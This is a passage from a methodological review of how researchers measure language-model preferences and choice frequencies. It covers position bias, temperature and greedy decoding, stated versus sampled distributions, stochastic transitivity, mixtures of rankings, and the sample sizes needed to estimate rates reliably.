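OLMo 2's developers published every stage of its training, and the error rose with each one, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example replies, 0.41 after training on preferred replies, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Extra training on computer code, without instructions, did not raise Qwen 2.5's error in this way. The effect of tuning also varied by task. The tuned Llama matched the 70/30 target to within 0.02, better than its base model, but failed on the other four tasks.

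Gu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *D-Models and E-Models* that how much a model concentrates probability on one answer depends on its family. They asked eight models to write a long list of digits following a stated distribution, and recorded the probabilities at each step. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 generally put more than 90% on a single digit each time, even when no digit had a target above 20%. Mistral Small and Gemma 2 stayed closer to the stated distribution.

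GPT-4o was in the less concentrated group here, unlike in separate calls, possibly because a model writing a list can balance new digits against earlier ones. Llama 3.1 did this successfully. Its probabilities at each step were far from the flat target, but its finished lists came close to it. Similar effects are likely when a researcher puts many questions in one conversation, since a near-certain answer may depend on what the model has already written.

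Neither study measured a model's own preferences. Both gave the model a distribution and asked it to follow instructions, and a model with real preferences of any strength could fail at that task. The results count against inferring the strength of a preference from answer frequency because they provide another explanation for lopsided answers.

### Training a model to split its answers

Further training can undo some of the concentration. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, worked with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that gave heads a probability of 68% when told to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. They sampled 64 replies to each prompt and rewarded a reply that chose option $x$ by

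$$2\left(q(x) - \hat{p}(x)\right)$$

where $q(x)$ is the target probability of $x$ and $\hat{p}(x)$ is the share of the other 63 replies that chose it. Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and 61 replies choose A. Each A then earns 2 × (0.70 − 60/63), or about −0.50, and each B earns 2 × (0.30 − 2/63), or about 0.54. Training makes the rare answer more likely until the shares match the target.

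After training, the probability of heads fell to 4%. For five types of distribution that the model had not met in training, the median error fell from 0.59 to 0.38, after subtracting the error that a perfect sampler would show by chance. Choosing the best temperature for each target, with knowledge of the answer, reduced the error only to 0.48. A simpler method, which trained the model directly on the target probabilities, reduced the error to 0.41 but lowered the model's MMLU score by 10 percentage points and its score on a test of following instructions by 23. Training with the reward on these tasks left both scores almost unchanged, although a later run on opinion questions and draws from an urn lowered the MMLU score by about 2 points.

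Arabi and colleagues show that training that has nothing to do with preferences can change answer frequencies, though they didn't test whether it also changed what the model prefers. If two developers started from the same model and only one trained their copy to sample faithfully, the two copies could give different answer frequencies on a question about values, even though neither developer had tried to change those values.

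### Is a stated distribution a better measure?

Since a tuned model can often describe a distribution that it can't sample from, researchers could ask it for percentages instead of sampling answers. The strongest evidence for this approach comes from predicting how people answer surveys. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions, and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 described people. The pooled answers had an average error of 0.46 against the real survey, compared with 0.22 for a single request for the percentages that didn't describe any people.

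Much of the sampling error came from a lack of variety. The researchers ran each of 100 combinations of person and question 50 times, and for 57 combinations the model gave the same answer every time. A real respondent might well do the same, so this alone isn't a fault. But the pooled answers were also too uniform across people, and describing actual Pew respondents didn't improve them.

Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's stated percentages were least accurate, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the sampled answers. Three open-weight models also did better with stated percentages than with sampled answers on a separate set of 24 questions.

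The two measures may also draw on the same information. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the personal description between calls, the error of GPT-4o's sampled answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The same changes brought the sampled answers of two Qwen models closer to the percentages the models stated. In Qwen3-8B, the distance fell from 0.51 to 0.29. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect in GPT-4o. Researchers may therefore be able to recover part of the stated distribution from samples if they vary the prompt enough.

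Other researchers have already switched to stated percentages. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used them in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* to compare models with respondents to the World Values Survey. They cite Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025), who found that stated percentages outperformed both token probabilities and sequences of sampled answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu's prompts included five example distributions to show the format, and the percentages also depended on the language of the prompt. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 in Chinese, its match with Chinese respondents rose from 0.80 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

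One objection is that a small model may be unable to describe a distribution accurately. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could name the type and parameters of most distributions correctly, but when Arabi and colleagues had it write out the probabilities, the lists had a median error of 0.71, about as bad as its samples.

Stated percentages can also be reproducible without being right. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models how likely a described traveller was to fly to each of 300 American airports. When they repeated requests at a temperature of 0.2, about half of the compared pairs of replies had the same top five destinations, and most of the variation was among unlikely destinations. Different models disagreed much more. Even Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters agreed on the top destination for only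 30% of the travellers. At most one of two conflicting distributions can be correct, and Huang and colleagues had no data on real travellers to check them against.

They also mention an argument by Hu and Levy (2023) that token probabilities represent a model more faithfully than its answers to questions about those probabilities. They reply that written percentages are good enough for studying consistency, which is all they claim to measure. But consistency is not enough to establish how strong a model's own preferences are. Ahnert and colleagues also found that stated distributions were less stable under rewording than written choices, even in the largest models.

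The bigger obstacle is that the favourable studies tested models' knowledge of other people. Correctly predicting a 70/30 split among Americans doesn't reveal the model's own preference. The split doesn't measure how strong the Americans' preferences are either, since the 70% may care much less than the 30%. To measure a model's own preference this way, a researcher would have to ask the model how likely it is to choose each option, or how much better it considers one of them. The first answer is a prediction that researchers can check by sampling, but they have no known correct answer against which to check the second.

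If the two measures disagree, the choice between them should depend on the purpose of the research. Suppose a model says it would choose an option 70% of the time, then chooses it in all 200 calls. The frequency is the better guide to what the model will do when someone deploys it with that prompt. The stated 70% might be evidence that the options are closer in value than the frequency suggests, but it might equally be a phrase that sounds moderate. A researcher could test this by gradually making the favoured option worse. If a small change is enough to make the model switch, the preference was weak, and the 200 identical answers show that even a small difference in value can produce the same choice every time.

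## How much of the variation between answers is noise?

When a model chooses each of two options in half its replies, there are at least four possible explanations. The model may be indifferent and pick at random. It may favour a letter or a position in the list, whichever option is there. It may choose one option under one wording of the question and the other option under another. Or it may rank the options differently from one reply to the next.

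The table shows the results each explanation predicts when a researcher tallies replies separately for each order and wording. The figures are invented and give the share of replies that choose option X over option Y.

| Explanation | Wording 1, X first | Wording 1, Y first | Wording 2, X first | Wording 2, Y first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Position bias | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
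| Sensitivity to wording | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixture of rankings | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every row averages 50%. Separate tallies reveal position bias and sensitivity to wording, but the researcher needs comparisons with other options to distinguish indifference from a mixture of rankings.

### Position bias

Suppose a model always answers "A". A researcher asks it to choose between X and Y, 100 times with X as option A and 100 times with Y as option A. The model picks X every time in the first set and Y every time in the second, so X scores 50%. Swapping the order keeps the bias from favouring either option, but the 50% doesn't show whether the model would prefer X without the bias.

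The correction that Buchanan and Foster apply to their logit gaps, half the difference between the two orders, can separate the two effects. Suppose the A-minus-B gap is 3.0 when X is option A, and 1.0 when Y is. If $c$ is X's lead on content and $b$ is the bonus for being option A, then

$$c + b = 3.0, \qquad -c + b = 1.0$$

Half the difference gives $c = 1.0$, and half the sum gives $b = 2.0$. The model leans towards X, but the effect of position is twice as large.

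Pooling the answers from both orders understates this preference. Greedy decoding answers "A" in both orders, so X scores 50%. Sampling at temperature 1 gives X 95% of the replies in one order and 27% in the other, an average of 61%. Without position bias, a gap of 1.0 would give X 73%. If the bonus for "A" were 5.0 instead of 2.0, the average would fall to 51%, and if each order were sampled 20 times, all 40 replies would be "A" about two-thirds of the time.

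Interpreting the corrected number as a preference assumes that the bonus is the same in both orders. Suppose a model has no preference, but gives option A a bonus of 3.0 only when the safer portfolio is listed first. The gaps are then 3.0 and 0, and the correction yields a preference of 1.5 for the safer portfolio.

Buchanan and Foster's test with identical portfolios isolates position bias, since an unbiased model would split its probability evenly between the letters. For portfolios that differed, they also counted how often a model chose the same letter in both orders, meaning that position decided the choice. The table gives their results for the open-weight models. The bonus column divides each model's average position bonus by its scale to express it in percentage points of expected return.

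| Model | Favoured letter's share, identical portfolios | Average bonus, points of return | Position decided, risk–return trade-offs | Position decided, portfolios of similar value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | over 99.9% | 0.4 | 4% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 99% | 1.0 | 20% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 14B | over 99.9% | 2.2 | 16% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 2.9 | 18% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 3.6 | 15% | 59% |
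| Ministral 3 8B | 96% | 3.9 | 9% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 4.5 | 14% | 38% |

All five closed models also heavily favoured one letter, choosing it from about 96% of the time (Claude 4.5 Haiku) to nearly always (Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite).

Gemma 4 looks like the most position-biased of the open-weight models when the two portfolios are identical, but it is the least affected by position when they differ. Its logit gap averaged more than 10 between identical portfolios, while its average position bonus on different portfolios was only 0.57, in favour of B. The identical-option test therefore shows that a model has a position bias, but not how much that bias affects its choices between different portfolios.

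Position never decided a choice when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. Across the seven models, it decided 14% of choices that required a trade-off and 42% of choices between portfolios of similar value. Buchanan and Foster's own counts therefore contradict one statement in their paper, that models show position bias only when the portfolios are identical and that the bias so has no economic consequence.

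Asking for reasoning before the choice increased the bias in all four models tested this way. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average bonus rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits. The scale rose too, but the bonus still grew from about 4 to 14 points of return. In Qwen 3 8B, the bonus also switched from favouring A to favouring B.

### Raising the temperature

When a model answers "A" every time under greedy decoding, sampling at a higher temperature can reveal its preference, if it has one. In the example with gaps of 3.0 and 1.0, moving from greedy decoding to temperature 1 raised X's pooled share from 50% to 61%. But temperature divides the effect of content and the position bonus by the same number, so it can't strengthen one relative to the other. As temperature rises, a model with a position bonus and no preference moves from always choosing "A" towards a random choice between the letters, and X scores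 50% throughout.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on 3,600 hotel-booking tasks built from 179 real hotels in New York. Each model saw every task in two listing orders at temperature 0, and Kireyev retested some models at a higher temperature. Five models were "position-locked", meaning they followed the listing order in more than 85% of choices. They chose the first option between 88% of the time (Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B) and 100% of the time (Llama 3.2 1B).

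At temperature 0.7, four of the five models still chose the first option at least 89% of the time. The rate for the fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, fell from 98.5% to 52.2%. Price, reviews and the other attributes explained almost none of its choices (a pseudo-R² of 0.031, where 0 means no explanatory power). Kireyev calls this noise around a positional habit, although the 52.2% rate alone could look like the result of weighing up the hotels.

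Llama 3.1 8B was position-locked on the hotel prompt, yet it split its choices between identical portfolios more evenly than any other open-weight model. Greedy decoding partly explains the difference, because it always picks the most probable answer, however small its lead. But the model was still locked at temperature 0.7, so the hotel prompt, which lists ten attributes per room, must also have produced a stronger bias than the portfolio prompt. Position bias therefore has to be measured again for each new prompt.

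### Sensitivity to wording

Rewording a question can change a model's position bias as well as its preference. In the portfolio study, when models chose between identical portfolios, a more compact layout reduced the favoured letter's share from 96% to 64% in Ministral 3 8B. Another rewording raised it from 60% to 91% in Gemma 2 9B.

In the hotel study, wording changed the strength of the models' preference for better reviews much more than its direction. Kireyev estimated how much more a model would pay per night for one extra point on a ten-point review score. Adding a mild description of the client raised Gemma 2 9B's estimate from $70 to $215, and asking for reasoning lowered Phi-4 Mini's from $1,020 to $147. All six retested models still preferred better reviews under every format, and the ranking of the models stayed similar.

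Whether variation between prompt wordings counts as noise depends on the claim. A company that will deploy a model with one fixed prompt needs the model's answer to that prompt, and an average over other wordings could mislead it. For a claim about what a model prefers in general, the variation is a source of error, and sampling a single prompt more times won't reduce it.

### One noisy ranking

If a model has a single ranking and its answers vary only because of noise, the choices between different pairs have to fit together. Under a random utility model with independent shocks, if X is worth at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then X leads Z by the sum of the other two leads. The model should therefore choose X over Z at least as often as it chooses X over Y or Y over Z. This condition is *strong stochastic transitivity*:

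$$p_{XZ} \ge \max(p_{XY},\, p_{YZ}) \quad \text{whenever } p_{XY} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{YZ} \ge \tfrac12$$

Here $p_{XY}$ is the probability of choosing X over Y. If $p_{XY}$ is 70% and $p_{YZ}$ is 60%, the condition requires $p_{XZ}$ to be at least 70%, and with softmax noise $p_{XZ}$ should be 78%.

A mixture of rankings can break this condition. Suppose a model ranks the options X, Y, Z in 60% of its replies and Z, X, Y in the other 40%. It then always chooses X over Y and chooses Y over Z 60% of the time. The condition requires it to always choose X over Z, but it does so only 60% of the time. The pooled answers don't fit any single ranking, even though each reply follows a consistent one.

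*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests for this pattern in seven open-weight models. It uses four tasks with 50 items each: which of two jokes is funnier, which American city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked the public about such dilemmas. The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and under four prompts, two of which assigned a role such as professional comedian.

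The researchers measured how far $p_{XZ}$ fell short of the required level, averaged over all triples of items. Some shortfall is inevitable with a limited number of samples, so they estimated how much to expect if the choices came from one noisy ranking. They scored each item by its average win rate and fitted a curve from differences in score to choice probabilities, requiring only that it never slope downwards. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve and compared their shortfalls with the observed one.

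The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess remained when the researchers analysed each prompt and order separately, so pooling different conditions did not cause it. The excess varied greatly, and was typically 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas but 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

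The control for letters is weaker. The researchers labelled the items with random letters to avoid label bias, but according to their published procedure they drew the two letters once per pair and kept them for all of that pair's prompts. If a model favoured Q over F, the item labelled Q had an advantage in every prompt for that pair. Such advantages would vary from pair to pair and look like inconsistency, even within a fixed prompt and order. Chawla and colleagues note that the test could be repeated with fixed labels, but did not do so.

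### Several rankings

To explain the inconsistencies, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each answer, the language model first draws ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then picks at random with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise follows the scores $\theta$ in that ranking:

$$p_{XY} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\frac{1}{1+\exp(\theta_{Yk}-\theta_{Xk})}\right]$$

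The effective number of rankings, which is the exponential of the entropy of the weights $\pi_k$, summarises each fit. It is 1 when one ranking has all the weight and 2 when two rankings have equal weight. The human answers to the moral dilemmas split into three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, so their effective number is 2.6. The ranking with the most weight favours saving children and pregnant women, while the second favours saving doctors and executives.

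The table gives the number for each language model, followed in brackets by the typical excess shortfall in percentage points. An asterisk marks fits that did not converge well.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 (7.8) | 4.08 (2.1) | 1.64* (2.4) | 2.99 (1.7) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 (2.6) | 1.99 (1.9) | 2.00 (1.2) | 2.18 (1.7) |
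| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 (8.6) | 1.00 (4.1) | 1.00 (2.8) | 1.00 (2.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 (3.3) | 1.00 (3.1) | 3.12 (1.1) | 1.00 (1.1) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 (9.2) | 1.00 (7.7) | 3.49* (5.8) | 4.86 (6.3) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* (3.9) | 4.48 (5.5) | 1.88 (3.8) | 3.03 (3.0) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 (8.6) | 2.97* (not reported) | 1.00 (1.7) | 1.11 (0.02) |

Extra rankings can fit noise, so the researchers also hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. It gained most on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or nothing on jokes and city populations. This is the best evidence in the paper, because letter bias that differs at random between pairs could not help to predict the hidden ones.

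The results don't show that the mixture explains most of the inconsistency. In eight cases the fit found a single ranking, so something other than a mixture must cause the excess shortfall there. That excess averaged 3.3 points, compared with 4.1 in the other cases that have a figure. OLMo 3 had one ranking of half-lives and one of the largest excesses in the table.

The estimated numbers of rankings are also not very reliable. The paper attributes the small gains on jokes and city populations to fits with close to one ranking, but its table has values as high as 3.49 and 4.86 for those tasks. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, and the estimates for several models are close to five. The paper also reports two rates of inconsistency for DeepSeek-R1 on city populations, 5.7% and 42% of triples.

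Some of the fitted rankings might reflect differences between prompts. The researchers tested for inconsistency within each prompt and order, but fitted the mixture to answers pooled across all prompts and orders. If a model ranks jokes differently when prompted to play a comedian, the fitted mixture could include two rankings even though each prompt produces only one.

Chawla and colleagues name two further explanations from research on human choice: people may compare options on several dimensions, and the noise affecting different options may be correlated. Both could make similar options easier to compare. Suppose a model chooses between sacrificing an executive who crosses on red and the same executive crossing on green, and sacrifices the one crossing on red 95% of the time because only the signal differs. Against an athlete, it sacrifices the red-light executive 61% of the time and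 the green-light executive 60%. This breaks strong stochastic transitivity, since 61% is below 95%, even though the model has only one ranking. A mixture could also fit these numbers and predict hidden pairs, because the same pattern would recur with doctors and athletes. The paper compares the mixture only with simpler single-ranking models, so its results don't rule out either explanation.

A stricter test could show where mixtures fail. No ranking can put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X at once, so for any mixture of rankings

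$$p_{XY} + p_{YZ} + p_{ZX} \le 2$$

If a model makes each of these choices 90% of the time, the probabilities add up to 2.7, which no mixture can produce. The paper doesn't report how many triples exceed the limit.

In other cases, pairwise answers can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from indifference. A model that follows each of two opposite rankings half the time would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time, as an indifferent model would. Each answer comes from a separate call, so a researcher can't see which choices came from the same ranking. Asking for a full ranking in each reply would help, because a mixture would produce two opposite groups of rankings, while an indifferent model would produce all kinds.

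The factual tasks also show that a model's answers can fit several rankings without the model having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third by population in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in the largest one (it is 19th). Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They say their rankings describe behaviour "as if" it came from preferences, without implying any mechanism. They have not checked the rankings against the models' reasoning or internal activity.

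### Why the portfolio choices looked consistent

Buchanan and Foster found few inconsistencies of this kind. In their test of transitivity, ten of the twelve models were consistent on at least 96% of the triples scored, and Qwen 3 8B was just below that level. Claude 4.5 Haiku was consistent on only 86%, with a cycle in about one triple out of seven. Buchanan and Foster overlook this exception in their summary of the results.

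Their test used a weaker condition. If a model usually chooses X over Y and Y over Z, it must also usually choose X over Z. The executives and the athlete pass, because 95%, 60% and 61% are all above half. The 60/40 mixture of two rankings also passes, as does any mixture of two strict rankings with unequal weights, because the majority choice always matches the ranking with more weight. Near-perfect scores on this test are therefore compatible with the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues propose.

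The tasks differed too. Each portfolio had two numbers, printed in the prompt, while the moral dilemmas involved people who differed in age, sex, occupation and whether they were crossing legally. Both studies tested Gemma 4 31B, and their results are compatible. The model was consistent on 97% of the portfolio triples, but its choices in the moral dilemmas broke the stronger condition by more than noise would explain.

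### Do stated values fit one utility function?

Averaging many answers removes random variation, so any disagreement that remains must be systematic. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, used this to test the self-consistency of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They described a person's tastes and asked for dollar values in two ways. In one, they asked for the most this person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. In the other, they presented two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to find the offers equally good.

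The two kinds of answer should agree. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay $300 for one room and $350 for another, and the rooms cost $250 and $280. The first room is worth $50 more than its price and the second $70 more, so the second room's price would have to rise by $20 to make the person indifferent. If the model's average answer to the direct question is that its price must fall by $10, no single set of values fits both answers.

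Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and found the values that best fitted all the averages. They assumed only that a dollar of price cancels a dollar of value, and used no formula relating a room's features to its value. The fit failed for five models in all nine combinations of product and described person, and for Qwen 3.6 27B in four. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question differed by more than sampling error in 42% to 88% of comparisons, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13%.

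These results show that part of the variation between answers is not random and that taking more samples would not remove it. The models were predicting someone else's preferences, so the results don't show that they lack consistent preferences of their own. The study did not put the same questions to people, so we don't know whether they would do better.

### Noisy choices in economics

According to Ford and colleagues' summary of the research, people also report preferences that form cycles, but mostly among options of nearly equal value, and serious inconsistencies are rare once researchers allow for noise. Similarly, the portfolio study found that position bias decided only choices without a clear winner.

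Economists estimate preferences from such choices by varying the options' attributes and measuring how the probability of choosing each option changes. Dividing the effect of one attribute by the effect of another cancels the scale of the noise, as it did for risk aversion in the portfolio study. Kireyev used this method to estimate that GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for an extra review point, GPT-5.4 Mini $222 and GPT-5.4 Nano $500. The method gave no usable ratio for the position-locked models, because their choices hardly responded to price or review score.

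The form of the noise also matters. Buchanan and Foster cite the economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester, who showed in 2018 that in a common model of risk, the difference in value between two gambles shrinks towards zero as risk aversion becomes extreme. If the noise stays the same size, a very cautious chooser then looks almost indifferent, so choosing the safe gamble 60% of the time could reflect either mild or extreme caution. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem with a formula in which the difference keeps growing with risk aversion.

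Economists also get the most information from choices where both options are about equally likely. In the standard logit model, the information in one answer is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so a question that splits the answers evenly gives about 25 times as much information as one where 99% of the answers are the same. Position bias is also most likely to determine a language model's answer on these close questions.

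## How do greedy decoding and single samples distort reported rates?

Studies of model preferences often report one rate for a whole set of questions, such as the share of dilemmas in which a model picks the selfish option. They may collect only one reply per question, using either greedy decoding or a single random sample. Greedy decoding can move the rate by tens of percentage points, and repeating it doesn't correct the error. A single random sample per question gives the right rate on average, but it reveals little about any one question.

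### Greedy decoding turns each question into 0 or 1

Suppose 100 dilemmas each offer a selfish option and a fair one. A model picks the selfish option 40% of the time on 60 of the dilemmas and 90% of the time on the other 40. Its overall rate of selfish choices is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 90% = 60%. If greedy decoding returns the more frequent answer to each dilemma, it gives the fair option on the first 60 and the selfish option on the other 40, so the reported rate of selfish choices is 40%.

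Greedy decoding can also overstate the rate. A second model picks the selfish option 60% of the time on 60 dilemmas and 10% of the time on the other 40. Its true rate is 40%, but greedy decoding reports 60%. A study that used greedy decoding would therefore conclude that the second model is more selfish than the first, even though the second model's true rate is lower.

Greedy decoding distorts rates most when a model's answers are close to evenly split. If a model picks the selfish option 45% of the time on every question, greedy decoding gives a rate of 0%, and at 55% it gives 100%. It causes no distortion on questions that a model always answers the same way, as tuned models often do.

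Low temperatures and top-p truncation also distort the rate. The table shows the first model's rate under several settings, assuming a single token decides each answer.

| Setting | Selfish rate, 60 dilemmas | Selfish rate, 40 dilemmas | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 40% | 100% | 64% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 31% | 99% | 58% |
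| Temperature 0.2 | 12% | 100% | 47% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% | 40% |

Top-p truncation raises the overall rate here and a low temperature lowers it, so a reader can't correct for unreported settings by assuming they all shift the rate in the same direction.

Low temperatures and top-p sampling distort the rates of rare answers most. A model that picks one of two options 5% of the time at temperature 1 picks it about 1.5% of the time at temperature 0.7 and 0.3% at temperature 0.5. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, the model never picks that option, because the other option's 95% probability already exceeds the threshold. A study of dangerous behaviour that used this threshold could report a rate of zero no matter how many samples it drew.

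### The greedy answer can be a minority answer

Greedy decoding can even return the less frequent answer when the model writes some text before it chooses. Suppose a model begins its reasoning with fairness 40% of the time, with cost 35% of the time and with speed 25% of the time. It chooses A whenever it begins with fairness and B otherwise. Greedy decoding always begins with fairness and so returns A, although the model chooses B in 60% of sampled replies.

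A longer reply has more points where sampling could have picked a different token. If a greedy reply has 100 tokens and each had a probability of 97%, the whole reply had a probability of only about 5%. The other 95% of replies would be worded differently and may or may not reach the same conclusion, so a researcher has to sample some of them to find out.

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a test of school mathematics. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if the cost comes to more than $10 per class attended. The question is how many classes he can miss. Greedy decoding from Qwen2-7B gave the correct answer, 4, but 89% of 128 sampled replies were wrong. The greedy reply was right by luck, because it calculated that each class cost $6 and then subtracted that 6 from the ten classes. The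 wrong answers included 1, 9, 10 and 16, so 4 may still have been the most common single answer. Even so, the greedy score of 100% on this question greatly overstates the model's 11% accuracy under sampling.

### One sample per question

A single sample at temperature 1 is also either 0 or 1, but the model's probabilities determine how often each occurs. In the first example, one sample per dilemma gives an average of 24 selfish answers from the first 60 dilemmas and 36 from the other 40, so the expected rate equals the true rate of 60%.

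Any particular run will miss that figure by some amount. If $p_i$ is the probability of the selfish option on dilemma $i$, and the researcher draws $k$ independent samples for each of $n$ dilemmas, the standard error of the overall rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{k}}$$

Each of the 60 dilemmas contributes 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to the sum and each of the other 40 contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which makes 18 in total. With one sample each, the standard error is √18/100, or 4.2 percentage points, and 95% of runs would report a rate between about 52% and 68%. With ten samples each, it falls to 1.3 points. (Averaging token probabilities at the decisive token can reduce it further, if the interface returns them.)

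The error is larger when researchers compare models. If two models each answer these 100 dilemmas once, with similar probabilities, the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 6 points, so a gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance.

Single samples do much worse on individual questions. In the example, a researcher would expect 60 selfish answers, 24 of them from dilemmas where the model usually picks the fair option. Another 4 dilemmas would show a fair answer although the model usually picks the selfish one. A list of dilemmas on which the model is selfish would therefore misclassify 28 of the 100. Greedy decoding would classify all 100 correctly but get the overall rate wrong by 20 points. The suitability of either method depends on whether the claim is about the average or about particular questions.

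### How many samples does one question need?

Ten samples still leave a lot of uncertainty about one question. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ samples, the *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible true rates:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a model picks an option in 7 of 10 samples, the interval is about 40% to 89%, so the researcher can't be confident that the model picks it more than half the time. With 70 of 100, the interval is 60% to 78%.

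A majority vote over ten samples doesn't settle close questions either. If the model's true rate of choosing the selfish option is 40%, that option wins the vote 17% of the time and ties 20% of the time. Across the 60 dilemmas in the example, the vote would give the wrong answer on about 10 and tie on about 12.

If a behaviour never appears in a set of samples, its rate could still be above zero, but the number of samples limits how high it could plausibly be. For a behaviour with rate $p$, the chance of no occurrences in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence. The bound is about 26% for 10 samples and 3% for 100. For larger samples, it is approximately $3/n$.

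This calculation needs independent samples. Ten greedy replies to one prompt contain about as much information as one, because greedy decoding involves no random sampling. If the 100 samples come from 100 different questions, the 3% limit applies to the average rate over those questions. The model could still show the behaviour half the time on one of them, since a single reply to that question would miss it half the time.

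### Error from the choice of questions

More samples can't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, separate the two sources of error. They treat the questions as a random draw from a larger population in which the model's rate has mean $\mu$ and varies between questions with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the measured rate is then

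$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu - \mu^2 - \sigma^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the researcher draws more samples per question. The second comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions reduce it. In the example, $\mu$ is 0.6 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.06, which gives these standard errors in percentage points:

| Design | Replies | Error for these exact questions | Error for the population of questions |
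|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 1 sample each | 100 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 100 questions, 10 samples each | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 questions, 1 sample each | 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 questions, unlimited samples | no limit | 0 | 2.4 |

A researcher who wants to make a general claim about a model and can collect 1,000 replies should therefore ask 1,000 questions once each rather than 100 questions ten times each. Repeats are useful when the claim concerns particular questions or when good questions are scarce.

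The formula understates the uncertainty in many real studies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that questions from the same source may not be independent. If a researcher writes 100 dilemmas by changing the names and numbers in 10 templates, the effective number of questions may be closer to 10 than to 100. No formula accounts for the chance that the templates differ from the situations the claim is about.

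### Measured gaps between greedy and sampled scores

Most direct comparisons use tests with correct answers. Zhang and colleagues ran four open-weight models on four benchmarks, once with greedy decoding and 50 times per question at temperature 0.7. The models reasoned in writing before they answered. Scores for the two extreme benchmarks were as follows:

| Model | IFEval, greedy | IFEval, sampled | MuSR, greedy | MuSR, sampled |
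|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.5% | 71.1% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.6% | 80.2% | 56.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.6% | 71.2% | 49.2% | 50.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.4% | 49.8% | 49.7% | 50.8% |

For all four models, greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and lower on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Llama 3.1 8B's gaps of 3.4 and 4.2 points are too large to be sampling error, which is only about 0.2 points on these exact questions with 50 samples per question. On the other two benchmarks, the two methods were usually within half a point, although Ministral scored 39.7% with greedy decoding and 36.3% with samples on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

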